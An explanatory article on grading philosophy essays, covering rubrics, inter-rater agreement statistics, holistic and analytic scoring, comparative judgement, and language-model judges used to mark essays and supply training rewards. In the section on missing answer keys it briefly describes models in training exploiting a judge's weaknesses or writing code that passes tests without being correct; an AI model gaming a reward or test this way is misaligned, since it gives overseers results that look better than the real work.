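# Grading philosophical writing with rubrics and language models

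## What it means to grade a philosophy essay

Grading a philosophy essay means judging how well its writer argues for a claim. Teachers and examiners usually give a letter or a number. Many of them work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually describes each level of quality. Each criterion is one quality to judge, such as the treatment of objections. Since 2023 researchers have also tried using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade essays, and developers now use marks from such models to train other models. Philosophy is difficult for all of these graders because it has no answer key, so they can't look up whether people have free will and mark an essay right or wrong.

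### The essay and its conclusion

An argumentative essay states a thesis, gives reasons for it, raises objections and replies to them. Pryor, in *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, a handout for undergraduates, says that an essay cannot just report the student's opinions or those of other philosophers. A student who states a view without giving reasons earns little credit. Her reasons should start from premises that an opponent could accept, and she should raise the most pressing objections herself. Pryor also advises a small thesis. A student cannot settle whether the mind is physical in five or six pages, but she may be able to show that one argument for that view has a gap. An essay can also end without a verdict. A student who finds an objection she cannot answer may change her thesis and explain why the problem is hard, which Pryor counts as a valuable result.

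Philosophy essays are graded on how well they argue, so two essays with opposite conclusions can both earn top marks. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Suppose Alice defends the theory and Bob attacks it. Bob might point to trolley cases, imagined emergencies in which many people feel that an action can be wrong even though it saves more lives, or he might argue that the theory breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. Without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, a grader can see that the infinity objection doesn't apply if Alice limited her claim to finite cases, or that the trolley objection challenges a more central part of the theory but depends more on the reader's intuitions. An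 essay for utilitarianism that answers the trolley objection and an essay against it that rebuts Alice's best answer could both deserve an A. Cooper and colleagues call such questions conceptual, meaning that they have no accessible true answer and no widely accepted method, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments.

Pryor tells students that the graders may disagree among themselves about the correct conclusion but "will have no trouble agreeing" about how well a paper argues for it. Cooper and colleagues have some evidence for this prediction. They rated short critiques of philosophical texts on scales from 0 to 1. Four people rated all 52 critiques in a test set, and two more rated some of them, without seeing one another's marks. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing the differences, and nearly all the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters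 came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. But one critique is weak evidence, and an instructor with a stack of papers doesn't have eight hours to discuss the marks. The raters also admit that their own intuitions influenced their marks where a critique relied on an imagined example.

### Three kinds of grader

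An instructor reads the essay, compares it with the rubric or with a standard formed over years of marking, and gives it a mark with comments.

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to mark texts. To prompt one, a researcher puts the instructions, the rubric and the essay into a single message and asks for marks in a fixed format. Some researchers add a few texts with the correct marks attached. The model replies, often with reasons followed by numbers, and a program extracts the numbers. Cooper and colleagues print one such reply from Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model. It has seven headings, each with a few sentences of comment and a mark, and reads much like an examiner's report. The model gave the critique an overall mark of 0.9, while three human raters had given it 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. This was one of the model's worst errors in the dataset, but a reader could not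 have told that from the tone of the reply.

Developers can also turn a model judge's marks into a reward, the number that a training procedure pushes a model to increase. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, the judge marks each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. A reward based on the judge's marks on a rubric's criteria is called a rubric reward, and one based on marks for the reasoning steps as well as the finished text is called a process reward. Grading errors matter more in training than in a classroom, where an instructor who overrates confident prose gives some students better marks than they earned. A model judge with the same weakness will, over many cycles, train a model to write confident prose.

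*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the rubric to educational measurement and names four properties it should have. Its criteria should be explicit, clearly structured, independent of one another, and separately verifiable by different graders. Philosophy meets the last condition only in part, because anyone can verify that an essay states its thesis on the first page, but whether it answers the strongest objection is itself a philosophical question.

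### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent marking gives the same result. In an article for medical researchers, McHugh explains that different graders may disagree with one another, and that a single grader may disagree with his or her own earlier mark. As an example of the second problem, McHugh cites a study of people reading the same bone X-rays more than once, in which the reliability coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

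Validity is how far a mark measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A grader who always gave the longest essay the highest mark would be perfectly reliable but would measure nothing a philosopher cares about. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a reliable but invalid instrument to a thermometer stuck at one reading, and tests whether model judges have the same fault. Seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, so the result bears on philosophy only by analogy. Some edits to the claims, such as a change of register or clause order, left the substance alone. Others altered it, for example by removing a hedge or stretching a finding to a wider population, and human annotators confirmed the direction of each change. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, which is very reliable, but changed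 it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Equally small edits can matter in philosophy, where replacing "some" with "all" in a premise may make a sound argument unsound.

A mark that is valid for one purpose can also be invalid for another. In *Conversation Starter*, a post for philosophy teachers, Mitchell-Yellin imagines two students, Jack and Jill, who both hand in A papers without cheating and are graded fairly. Jack arrived with almost no experience of philosophy and worked hard all term. Jill had already taken many philosophy courses and barely tried. The instructor taught Jack a great deal and Jill nothing, yet their marks are identical. The same could be true if both papers earned a D. One reader objected that grades should record performance, just as race results should show the same time for a marathon runner and a recent beginner who finish a 10-kilometre race in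 the same second. That seems right about what a grade is for, but Mitchell-Yellin's point still holds, because a mark on a text measures the text and not how much the writer learned.

Two marks from different points in the term are better evidence of learning than one. If Jack goes from a C at midterm to an A at the end, he has probably learned something, provided that he wrote both essays. Language models weaken that inference. A student can now use one to produce an essay that looks like a good paper "with minimal philosophical effort", according to *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models*, a paper for the journal *Teaching Philosophy*.

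### How to measure agreement

Suppose two graders sort 50 essays into A and B. The numbers are invented.

| | Grader 2 gives A | Grader 2 gives B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 gives A | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Grader 1 gives B | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

They agree on 23 + 13 = 36 essays, so their percent agreement is 72%. That sounds respectable until one asks how often they would agree by luck. Each gives an A to 60% of the essays. If they did so at random, both would give an A to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the essays and both would give a B to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which makes 52% in all. Kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this chance agreement:

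kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The two graders here disagreed on 28% of the essays, where chance would give 48%, so more than half of the disagreement expected from random marking remains.

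A kappa of 0.42 is "moderate" agreement on the scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977, where the moderate range is 0.41 to 0.60. McHugh thinks this scale is far too generous and calls every kappa below 0.60 inadequate, though that standard is meant for clinical data, where errors can harm patients. The estimate is also imprecise if it comes from only 50 essays, because the usual 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.16 to 0.68, or from slight to substantial agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

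Kappa also depends on how the grades are spread. If each grader gives 40 As instead of 30 and they still agree on 36 essays, percent agreement stays at 72%, but chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to about 0.13. Two graders who give nearly everyone an A will often agree, but their grades do little to tell the essays apart. Statisticians dispute how far kappa should correct for this, because the formula treats graders as if they guessed, and trained graders mostly do not. McHugh recommends calculating both percent agreement and kappa.

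Most marking schemes have more than two grades, so the size of a disagreement matters, and weighted kappa accounts for it. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) sets out the quadratic version, in which a disagreement between grades i and j on a scale of k grades has the weight (i − j)² / (k − 1)². On a five-grade scale, a gap of one grade has a weight of 1/16 and a gap of four grades has a weight of 1. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

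Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely their rank orders match. Neither measures whether the marks are equal. If an instructor gives five essays 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and a model judge gives the same essays 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, both correlations are 1.00 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80, but percent agreement is zero and plain kappa is −0.19. With a pass mark of 5, one student passes with the instructor and fails with the judge. A claim of "high agreement" therefore means little without the name of the statistic. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 65 studies and gave priority to weighted kappa because correlations can be high while the marks lie far apart. They classed only seven of the studies as dealing with essays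 that test knowledge of a subject, such as physics.

No agreement statistic can show which grader is right, and two graders may agree perfectly because they share a prejudice. McHugh quotes Cohen's observation that there is typically "no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

### Why the missing answer key matters for AI

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains as mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. A program runs the code against tests or checks the proof, and the result becomes the reward. The model in training then can't exploit a judge's weaknesses, but it may still find answers that pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits a gap in the tests. The check can be imperfect, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only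 that the reward be reliable enough for optimizing it to improve the real task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) notes that such rewards have brought strong gains in mathematics and coding, while many open-ended tasks rely on rubric rewards.

Philosophy is almost entirely open-ended. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises once someone has translated them into logical notation, but it cannot check whether the premises are plausible or whether an objection is fair to the opponent, which is mostly what instructors mark. Anyone who wants to train a model on philosophical argument therefore needs a trustworthy grader but has no answer key to test it against.

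Training on subjects with checkable answers may not by itself teach models to judge philosophy. Cooper and colleagues tested how well models from 2025 and earlier judged philosophical critiques with and without "thinking", or step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Thinking sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, generally by a small amount. Their best guess is that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it did not carry over to conceptual questions.

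## Writing a rubric for philosophy papers

An instructor can write down what a good essay does even without an answer key, but Earl (2013) observes that philosophy teachers' expectations and assignments differ considerably. Earl suspected that the expectations still overlap, and *Creating the best rubric for assessing argumentative writing in philosophy* is a plan for a workshop where teachers would find the overlap. They would each list what they look for, compare lists in pairs and groups, and agree on what counts as meeting or failing each expectation. They would then revise the draft rubric using the strengths and weaknesses that Earl's department had found in 50 papers by its own philosophy majors.

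### From a grid of points to described levels

Listing the qualities a rubric grades is easier than describing the levels of each, as one rubric from Carnegie Mellon University shows. In *Grading According to a Rubric*, Harrell (2005) explains that the rubric grew out of students' complaints that they didn't know what instructors wanted, and that marking was subjective and varied from student to student and over time. Harrell first put a short description of each letter grade in the syllabus, then turned these into a grid of seven qualities with points for each. Linda Farmer had recently described a similar "grading grid" in the same journal, with sections for minimum requirements, content and mechanics. Harrell agreed that a grid was very useful for marking, and found that it helped students more than bare labels such as "excellent". But students kept asking what a "well-developed argument"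 was, and while trying to answer them, Harrell began to wonder whether the instructor knew.

The old grid gave a paper 15 points for well-developed arguments, 12 for few logical errors, 9 for some logical errors and 0 for undeveloped arguments. Because the scale switched from development to errors and back, a grader had no obvious place for an argument that contained no errors but was thin. To fix this, Harrell described every level of every criterion.

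Harrell also drew a reason from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning first published in 1956 and later revised. It distinguishes remembering from more demanding tasks such as understanding, analyzing, evaluating and creating. A philosophy essay should show that the student remembers the arguments from class and can use them to build her own. If the criteria name these tasks, the instructor can check that the teaching, assignment and mark all concern the same skills.

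### Harrell's criteria

Harrell's handout *Paper Grading Rubric* gives the full text of a rubric with 17 criteria, each described at four levels: excellent, good, needs improvement and unacceptable.

Four of the criteria concern the student's own argument. The *thesis*, or main claim, is excellent if the paper states it clearly, good if it is obvious but never stated in one place, and in need of improvement if the reader has to reconstruct it. The *premises*, the reasons for the thesis, should each appear in a single statement where possible. The student should show which premises she takes for granted and which she will defend. She should defend the controversial ones, and any she takes for granted should be at least plausibly true. For *support*, the argument should be valid, meaning that the thesis must be true if the premises are, or the premises should at least make the thesis likely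 or plausible. For *counter-arguments*, a good paper answers the obvious objections, and an excellent one also finds and answers some that are not obvious. A paper that merely asserts that an objection fails needs improvement.

Four more criteria measure understanding. The grader checks how accurately the student reports the *text* and the *ideas* at issue, whether she breaks the problem into the right parts (*analysis*), and whether she combines material from different places into a coherent whole (*synthesis*).

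A student asked to assess someone else's *argument* or *position* gets the lowest level for only saying whether they agree. One who checks only whether the premises or the conclusion are true does slightly better. A good assessment of an argument also tests its validity and looks for fallacies, and an excellent one suggests how to repair it. Three more criteria, grouped under "creation", cover the originality and interest of the *thesis*, the *examples* and the *alternative positions*. A thesis that is obviously true, obviously false or not worth writing about needs improvement, even if the student states it clearly.

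The last four criteria are matters of style. *Clarity* includes grammar, definitions and accurate facts, and rules out slang and rhetorical questions. The *introduction* should plainly summarize the steps of the argument, the *body* should usually give each new premise its own paragraph or section, and the *conclusion* should address any remaining points instead of repeating the introduction.

Several of these criteria overlap, although the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues recommends independent criteria. A paper that ignores rival views can lose marks under counter-arguments, ideas and alternative positions, and a paper with bad examples can also lose marks under three criteria.

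Harrell doesn't use all 17 criteria at once. Students who answer a set question don't need to invent a thesis, and Harrell tells students to leave counter-arguments out of a short paper. For an essay on whether Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, knows anything, Harrell suggests 45 points for the argument, 30 for understanding, 10 for creation and 15 for style. Premises and support get 15 points each, and the thesis gets 5. A paper rated "good" on every criterion scores 79 out of 100, and one rated "needs improvement" on every criterion scores 58. A rating of "unacceptable" earns zero on that criterion, so the largest drop is between "needs improvement" and "unacceptable".

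### Other ways to write the standard

An instructor can also start from a competent paper and describe what moves the grade up or down. The University of Arizona's *Standards for Grading Philosophy Papers*, which Elizabeth Anderson developed from earlier departmental standards, are a reply to students who ask why a paper without significant errors didn't get an A. Such a paper gets a B. It covers the whole topic, argues consistently for a clear position, answers significant objections, makes good use of the readings and contains no significant misunderstandings. A B+ paper also has the beginnings of an original or powerful idea, such as a clever counterexample, or treats ordinary ideas in unusual depth. An A paper fully develops an original or powerful idea, systematically surveys the moves open to both sides, or gives an unusually sophisticated reading of a philosopher's text. A few significant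 mistakes lower the grade to a B−, and more frequent or pervasive ones lower it to a C. Silverstein (2008), in *Grading Standards*, used nearly the same scheme for a course on moral problems at Amherst College, but left out the A for an unusually sophisticated reading of a text.

These standards, unlike a points table, let students choose how to earn an A. In Arizona, a student can get one by making one brilliant point or by patiently laying out the whole debate, whereas Harrell's grader has to mark both kinds of paper on every criterion in use.

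The University of Washington's *Argument Criticism Rubric* is for a narrower assignment, in which the student reconstructs a philosopher's argument, objects to it and responds to the objection. Each of these three tasks is worth 20 points, and the remaining 40 go to mechanics such as citations, style and the definition of terms. The objection should be valid or at least strong. The student should state whether it targets a premise or an inference, and may not invent a weak objection just to refute it. The instructor can add up to 10 points for novelty and 5 for extra research, and can deduct points for digressions or calling an author "stupid".

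Many levels in this grid depend on a count. Two faulty sentences put the style mark at 7 or 8 out of 10, three put it at 5 or 6, and four at 2 to 4. Counting still requires judgment, such as whether an adverb was unnecessary, and a readable paper with five faulty sentences fits none of the descriptions. The grid also mistakenly lists distinguishing implicit from explicit premises among the errors that limit a reconstruction to 16 or 17 points, although the top level requires it. An instructor won't be misled by this, but a grader who followed the text literally would deduct points for good work.

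The University of Washington's *Qualifying Paper Rubric*, for doctoral students, has no numerical scores. Faculty write comments under five headings (thesis, argumentation, engagement with literature, organization, and prose), and the rubric describes only a clear pass. To earn one, a paper must make a recognizable philosophical "move" by the standards of its sub-field and deal with likely objections, especially those already in print. Faculty also discuss how the student worked, including how independent she was and whether she interpreted her reader's criticisms charitably. An anonymous marker could not judge these two things from the text alone.

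Two departmental schemes would be more familiar to most undergraduates. The University at Buffalo's *Undergraduate Grading Rubrics* describe five levels for thesis, organization, sources, argument and mechanics. Sacramento State's *Grading Standards for Philosophy Papers* sort papers into letter grades by clarity, completeness and correctness, and allow some leniency for second-language writers who repeat the same small error.

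| Rubric | Form of the result | Does the truth of the premises count? | Objections | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell | Four levels on each criterion, with points that vary by assignment | Yes, undefended premises must be at least plausible | Obvious ones for "good", unobvious ones too for "excellent" | Part of the top level for thesis and examples |
| University of Arizona | One letter, up or down from B | Not mentioned, though fallacies lower the grade | Expected for a B | One way to rise above a B |
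| University of Washington (argument criticism) | 100 points, with bonuses and penalties | Not mentioned, but an objection must state whether it attacks a premise's truth | 40 points, including responses | Bonus of up to 10 points |
| University of Washington (doctoral) | Comments only | Not mentioned | Expected, especially published ones | Thesis or argument must differ from published work |
| University at Buffalo | Five levels in five areas | Not for premises, but the best thesis is "plausible" | Anticipated and answered at the top level | The best thesis is "novel" |
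| Sacramento State | One letter | Not mentioned, but exposition must be correct | Not a separate requirement | Not mentioned |

All six rubrics have criteria for clear claims, relevant reasons and readable prose. They differ most on whether the truth of those claims and reasons should count. If graders ignore truth, a student can argue validly from absurd premises without losing marks for it, but if they count it, their own philosophical opinions affect the mark. Harrell's "at least plausibly true" is a compromise, since a grader can find a premise plausible without believing it. The rubrics also conflict on introductions. The Washington points grid gives full marks for an opening paragraph that outlines the rest of the paper, while Harrell tells students to summarize the steps of the argument instead of giving a detailed outline.

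### Marking a paragraph

Suppose a student hands in this short answer, invented for illustration, to the question whether we can wrong the dead.

> Breaking a promise to someone who has died does not wrong that person. To wrong someone is to make their life go worse, and nothing that happens after someone dies can make their life go worse. When my family sold the workshop my grandfather had asked us to keep, he felt nothing. Some people will say we still ought to keep such promises. Maybe so, but then we owe it to the living, who need to trust each other. Others say you can be harmed without knowing it, as when a friend betrays you in secret. But you might still find out about the betrayal, which a dead man cannot do.

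The thesis is easy to mark using Harrell's descriptions and the points from the *Matrix* assignment. The opening sentence states the thesis, so the thesis rates as excellent and earns 5 out of 5.

The premises are harder to grade. The student assumes that wronging people means making their lives go worse. One grader finds that natural and marks the premises as good, for 12 points out of 15. Another thinks of a stranger who sneaks into an empty house, looks around and leaves without a trace. The stranger seems to have wronged the owner, whose life is no worse for it. This grader considers the premise controversial and undefended, and marks the premises as needing improvement, for 9 points. Under Harrell's description, both graders should look for a defence of controversial premises, but they have to judge for themselves whether this one is controversial.

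The student's argument is valid, because anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the thesis. But to get an excellent mark on support, she must be aware of "exactly the kind of support" that her premises provide, while a good mark requires her to know only the general kind. Since she never says that the argument is meant to be valid, the grader has to guess what she knows to decide between 15 points and 12.

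Graders can also disagree about the objections and the student's reply. The point about keeping promises is not really an objection, since we could have a duty to keep promises without wronging the dead by breaking them. The secret betrayal is a real objection. An instructor who has taught the topic for years will call it obvious, but it may not be obvious for a first-year student who thought of it herself. Her reply also fails if the friend's secret is perfectly safe. A generous grader calls the reply thoughtful and gives 10 points, while a strict one thinks she has only claimed to refute the objection and gives 6.

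Two graders who both follow the rubric could give this paper anywhere from 32 to 42 out of 45 (71% to 93%). The Washington points grid would quickly rule out the top level for the objection, because the student doesn't say whether the betrayal case attacks a premise or an inference. But this matters less than whether the objection is any good.

### The case against rubrics

Critics say that students who know the criteria will write to satisfy them and stop thinking. The teaching assistants in Harrell's department feared that the rubric would make writing mechanical and give too much away. Harrell replied that many students may need to write mechanically at first, because they have to master the basics before they can be creative, and that humanities departments grade students on writing without teaching it. Writing templates raise the same worry. In *The four-sentence paper*, Earl (2014)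 describes an exercise in which students fill in "They say", "I say", "one might object" and "I reply", and considers the objection that it stifles creativity. The objection is less serious because Earl recommends the exercise as practice alongside full essays.

Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 critical publications from across education. They found that the evidence for the criticisms was, with few exceptions, neither direct nor strong, and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, though weak evidence for a criticism doesn't show that it is false. Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, summarize the review's reply to the concern about compliance, which is that studies tend to show students using rubrics to understand what teachers expect and to monitor their own work, and that the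 distortions come from high stakes. This is a good defence of a rubric that students use while drafting, but a weaker one of a rubric that only produces a final mark, since the mark is what carries the stakes.

Another complaint is that a rubric splits up something graders judge as a whole. Critics argue that no list of criteria is complete, that some qualities are hard to put into words, and that an essay can be better or worse than its parts suggest. Campbell and Bokhove trace most of this case to a 2009 paper by Sadler, which Panadero and Jonsson considered mainly anecdotal. The reply also cites a 2011 study by Bloxham and colleagues, in which assessors tended to judge the work as a whole and turn to the criteria afterwards. If graders work this way, rubrics may break up their judgement less than critics fear, but the marks on the separate criteria may not be the real reasons for the grade.

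Some philosophy teachers would drop a rubric's multiple levels of quality. In *Improving Student Learning with Aspects of Specifications Grading*, Vitale and Concepción (2021) recommend moving away from traditional grading toward specifications grading, in which work either meets a stated standard or does not. Linda Nilson, who invented the system, claims that it saves teachers time and improves student work, and Vitale and Concepción think she is mostly right. The instructor no longer has to distinguish "clear" from "pretty clear", but still has to decide whether a premise needed defending.

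Campbell and Bokhove advise teachers to describe substance, such as "a compelling thesis", instead of surface features, such as five paragraphs. They also suggest picking out the best essays first and deriving the criteria from them. Either way, the instructor faces a trade-off. Graders can easily agree on whether a paper has five paragraphs, but a student can write five paragraphs without having an argument. A compelling thesis is harder to write, but graders may disagree about whether a paper has one.

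## One overall mark, separate marks or comparisons between essays

A grader with a good rubric still needs a method of grading. In holistic scoring, she reads the whole essay and gives it one mark for overall quality. She may keep a list of criteria in mind, but she doesn't mark them separately. In analytic scoring, she gives each criterion its own mark and then combines the marks, usually as a weighted sum. In comparative judgement, she decides which of two essays is better instead of marking them, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a ranking.

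The University of Arizona's letter grades are holistic, and Harrell's points are analytic. Walland and Benton (2026) report in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* that exam boards in England commonly have a single marker score each essay analytically, though critics question how reliable this is.

### What the weights decide

Suppose a grader gives two essays these marks out of 10. The numbers are invented.

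| | Argument | Objections | Clarity | Total with weights of 40, 30 and 30% | Total with weights of 50, 20 and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Essay B | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

With the first set of weights, essay A gets 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.5, and essay B gets 7.6. Moving 10 percentage points from objections to argument puts A ahead by 0.6, even though the grader's marks for each criterion haven't changed. Each essay's mark for argument equals its mark for clarity, so only the weight on objections affects the totals. If that weight is w, A gets 9 − 5w and B gets 7 + 2w, so A wins whenever w is below 2/7, or about 29%. A department that chooses 25% has decided that a strong argument with a poor treatment of objections beats a decent argument with an excellent one. Philosophers could reasonably disagree about that.

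A weighted total also lets a strength make up for a weakness. The Arizona standards don't always allow this, since a paper has to answer significant objections to get a B. An instructor who agrees with them could set a minimum mark for answering objections, or score holistically.

The marking scheme in *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment* (Han and Huang, 2017) gave grammar a weight of 30% and content only 20%, although the essays were argumentative. The writers were Turkish undergraduates taking an English exam, so the emphasis on grammar made sense. But when Han and Huang interviewed four of the raters, three said that content had influenced their holistic marks most. Holistic raters also give some qualities more weight than others, but they don't state these weights, which may differ from rater to rater.

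Even when a rubric states its weights, each criterion's effect on the ranking also depends on how widely its marks vary. If nearly every essay in a class gets 7 or 8 for argument, but the marks for objections run from 2 to 10, objections will largely decide the ranking even with a weight of 20%.

### The halo effect

Analytic scoring assumes that the grader can judge each criterion separately, but often one impression affects them all. For example, a grader impressed by an elegant first page gives higher marks for argument and objections as well as for clarity. This is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920 after finding that officers' ratings of soldiers' separate qualities were too closely correlated to be believable.

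Research on essay raters supports the same conclusion. *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023) reports that raters tend to use their overall impression to mark separate features, even when they have a specific analytic rubric. The tendency is strongest for ideas and structure, which is a problem for philosophy because those features matter most there.

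Correlations between criteria can reveal a halo effect, but they can also have other causes. Suppose one grader's marks for argument and clarity correlate at 0.90 across 40 essays. That could be a halo effect, or students who argue well may also write clearly. A second grader's marks help to tell these apart. If the two graders' marks for argument correlate at only 0.60, the first grader's marks for clarity predict her marks for argument better than her colleague's marks for argument do. The most likely explanation is that her overall impression of each essay influenced both of her marks.

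Bouwer and colleagues used a checklist from a Dutch national assessment and cited the strong correlations between its three groups of items as evidence that the items could be added into one score, not as a warning. A halo would also produce strong correlations, although it is less likely to affect yes-or-no items such as "is there a formal salutation?"

The halo effect does the most harm in feedback. A grader who dislikes a student's prose may also give her a low mark for her replies to objections, and she may then spend a week revising those replies instead of her prose. Instructors can reduce the problem by marking one criterion for the whole class before starting the next, or by giving different criteria to different graders, but both methods take more time.

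### The same essays marked both ways

In 2007 Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by sample work or training for the graders. They did not find that rubrics alone make marks more valid. Later studies that compared separate marks with one overall mark on the same texts give little support to the preference for analytic rubrics, though none of these studies used philosophy essays.

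Han and Huang's study comes closest to testing holistic against analytic scoring on argumentative essays. Ten raters marked 36 essays holistically and then, three weeks later, marked the same essays analytically without being told that they had seen them before. Han and Huang estimated the share of the variation in marks that came from real differences between the essays. For a single rater, this share was 0.43 with holistic scoring and 0.41 with analytic scoring; for the average of all ten raters, it was 0.88 and 0.87. Either method would need six raters to reach 0.80.

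With analytic scoring, however, raters were more alike in strictness but disagreed more about which essays were better. Differences in overall strictness made up 18% of the variation in holistic marks but only 10% in analytic marks. If only the ranking matters, so that a rater's overall strictness makes no difference, the same data imply a single-rater reliability of 0.52 for holistic scoring and 0.45 for analytic scoring.

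This study has some weaknesses. Every rater used the holistic method first, so practice could have affected the analytic marks. The holistic rubric also listed the same five qualities as the analytic one, which made the methods more alike than they might be elsewhere. Finally, instructors deliberately chose a mix of strong, average and weak essays, which makes graders look more reliable than they would with a typical class.

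Bouwer and colleagues avoided the problem of order by assigning 36 untrained undergraduates at random to different methods. The undergraduates marked persuasive letters by Dutch schoolchildren on one of two tasks, some giving a holistic mark and others using a 15-item checklist. Lin and Xiao, in *A Study on Rater Reliability Under Holistic and Analytic Scoring*, had 15 raters score 300 samples from an English placement test both holistically and analytically.

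| Study | Texts | One grader, holistic | One grader, analytic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Huang | 36 argumentative essays | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Bouwer and colleagues, first task | 34 persuasive letters | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Bouwer and colleagues, second task | 34 persuasive letters | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Lin and Xiao | 300 placement-test samples | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because only Han and Huang's figures count differences in strictness as error. But within each row neither method consistently does better, and Bouwer and colleagues found no significant difference on either task. The assessor's experience may matter more than the method. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026), two assessors gave each undergraduate essay both a holistic and an analytic score.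 The two kinds of score didn't differ significantly, but experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than less experienced ones. This would be weaker evidence for the effect of experience if the experienced assessors also had more say in setting the final grade.

Since reliability doesn't favour either method, an instructor can choose based on the mark's purpose. Holistic scoring suits a final grade on a large stack of essays, because it is faster and lets an essay earn an A in a way the rubric's author didn't foresee. Analytic scoring suits a draft, because a student with 4 out of 10 for objections knows where to start revising. It also lets two graders who disagree see which criterion they disagree on. However, all the raters Han and Huang interviewed found analytic scoring very time-consuming.

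Sample essays are easy to add to either method. A third group of raters in Bouwer and colleagues' experiment placed each letter on a scale marked by five sample letters, from weak to strong. Differences between raters accounted for 8% of the variation in their marks, compared with 35% for holistic marks without samples. The samples were slightly less helpful for texts of another genre, so a philosophy instructor should probably use philosophy essays as samples.

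### Comparing essays in pairs

People often find it easier to compare two things than to rate one. Furlong, on the International Baccalaureate's blog, points out that we struggle to agree on how lifelike a drawing of an elephant is, but almost all of us would agree on which of two drawings is more lifelike. Alastair Pollitt, who introduced comparative judgement to educational assessment, also argued that it cancels out differences in strictness between judges. A strict judge may think both essays poor and a lenient one may think both good, but they can still agree on which is better.

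Judges' different priorities still affect the result when they compare essays. A judge who cares most about objections will prefer essay B from the table of weights, and one who cares most about the argument will prefer essay A. Like holistic scoring, comparative judgement doesn't show how judges weight the criteria.

The organizer collects many decisions from several judges and fits a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model. Each essay has a quality score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely one essay is to beat the other. If essay A has score a and essay B has score b, then

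P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Two essays with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. If essay A has a score of 1.17 and essay B has 0.50, the difference is 0.67. A's odds of winning are e^0.67, or about 1.95 to 1, which is a probability of 1.95 / 2.95, or about 66%. A computer finds the scores that make the judges' actual decisions most probable.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. The scores can therefore rank the essays in a class but can't show whether the best essay deserves an A. To turn the ranking into grades, the organizer has to include some essays whose grades are already known or set the grade boundaries separately.

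Judges don't need to compare every pair. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges ranked 357 design portfolios with 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The adaptive software used earlier results to pair portfolios of similar quality, because a comparison gives more information when its result is hard to predict.

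Even so, the method takes a lot of time. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher analysed 150 English essays by 16-year-olds that examiners had both marked and compared. The essays averaged about 500 words, and each comparison took 3.5 minutes. Comparing the essays took about as long as having three examiners mark every one, but the resulting scores predicted the students' other English results only about as well as marks from two examiners. The marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

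Benton and Gallacher also tested whether it helps to see two essays side by side. They took essays that several examiners had marked separately and treated the higher-marked essay in a pair as the winner of an imaginary comparison. When they fed these imaginary comparisons into the model, the scores predicted other results about as well as scores from real comparisons. The advantage of comparisons over a single examiner's mark seems to come from collecting many judgements and adjusting for strictness, which a department can also do with ordinary marks.

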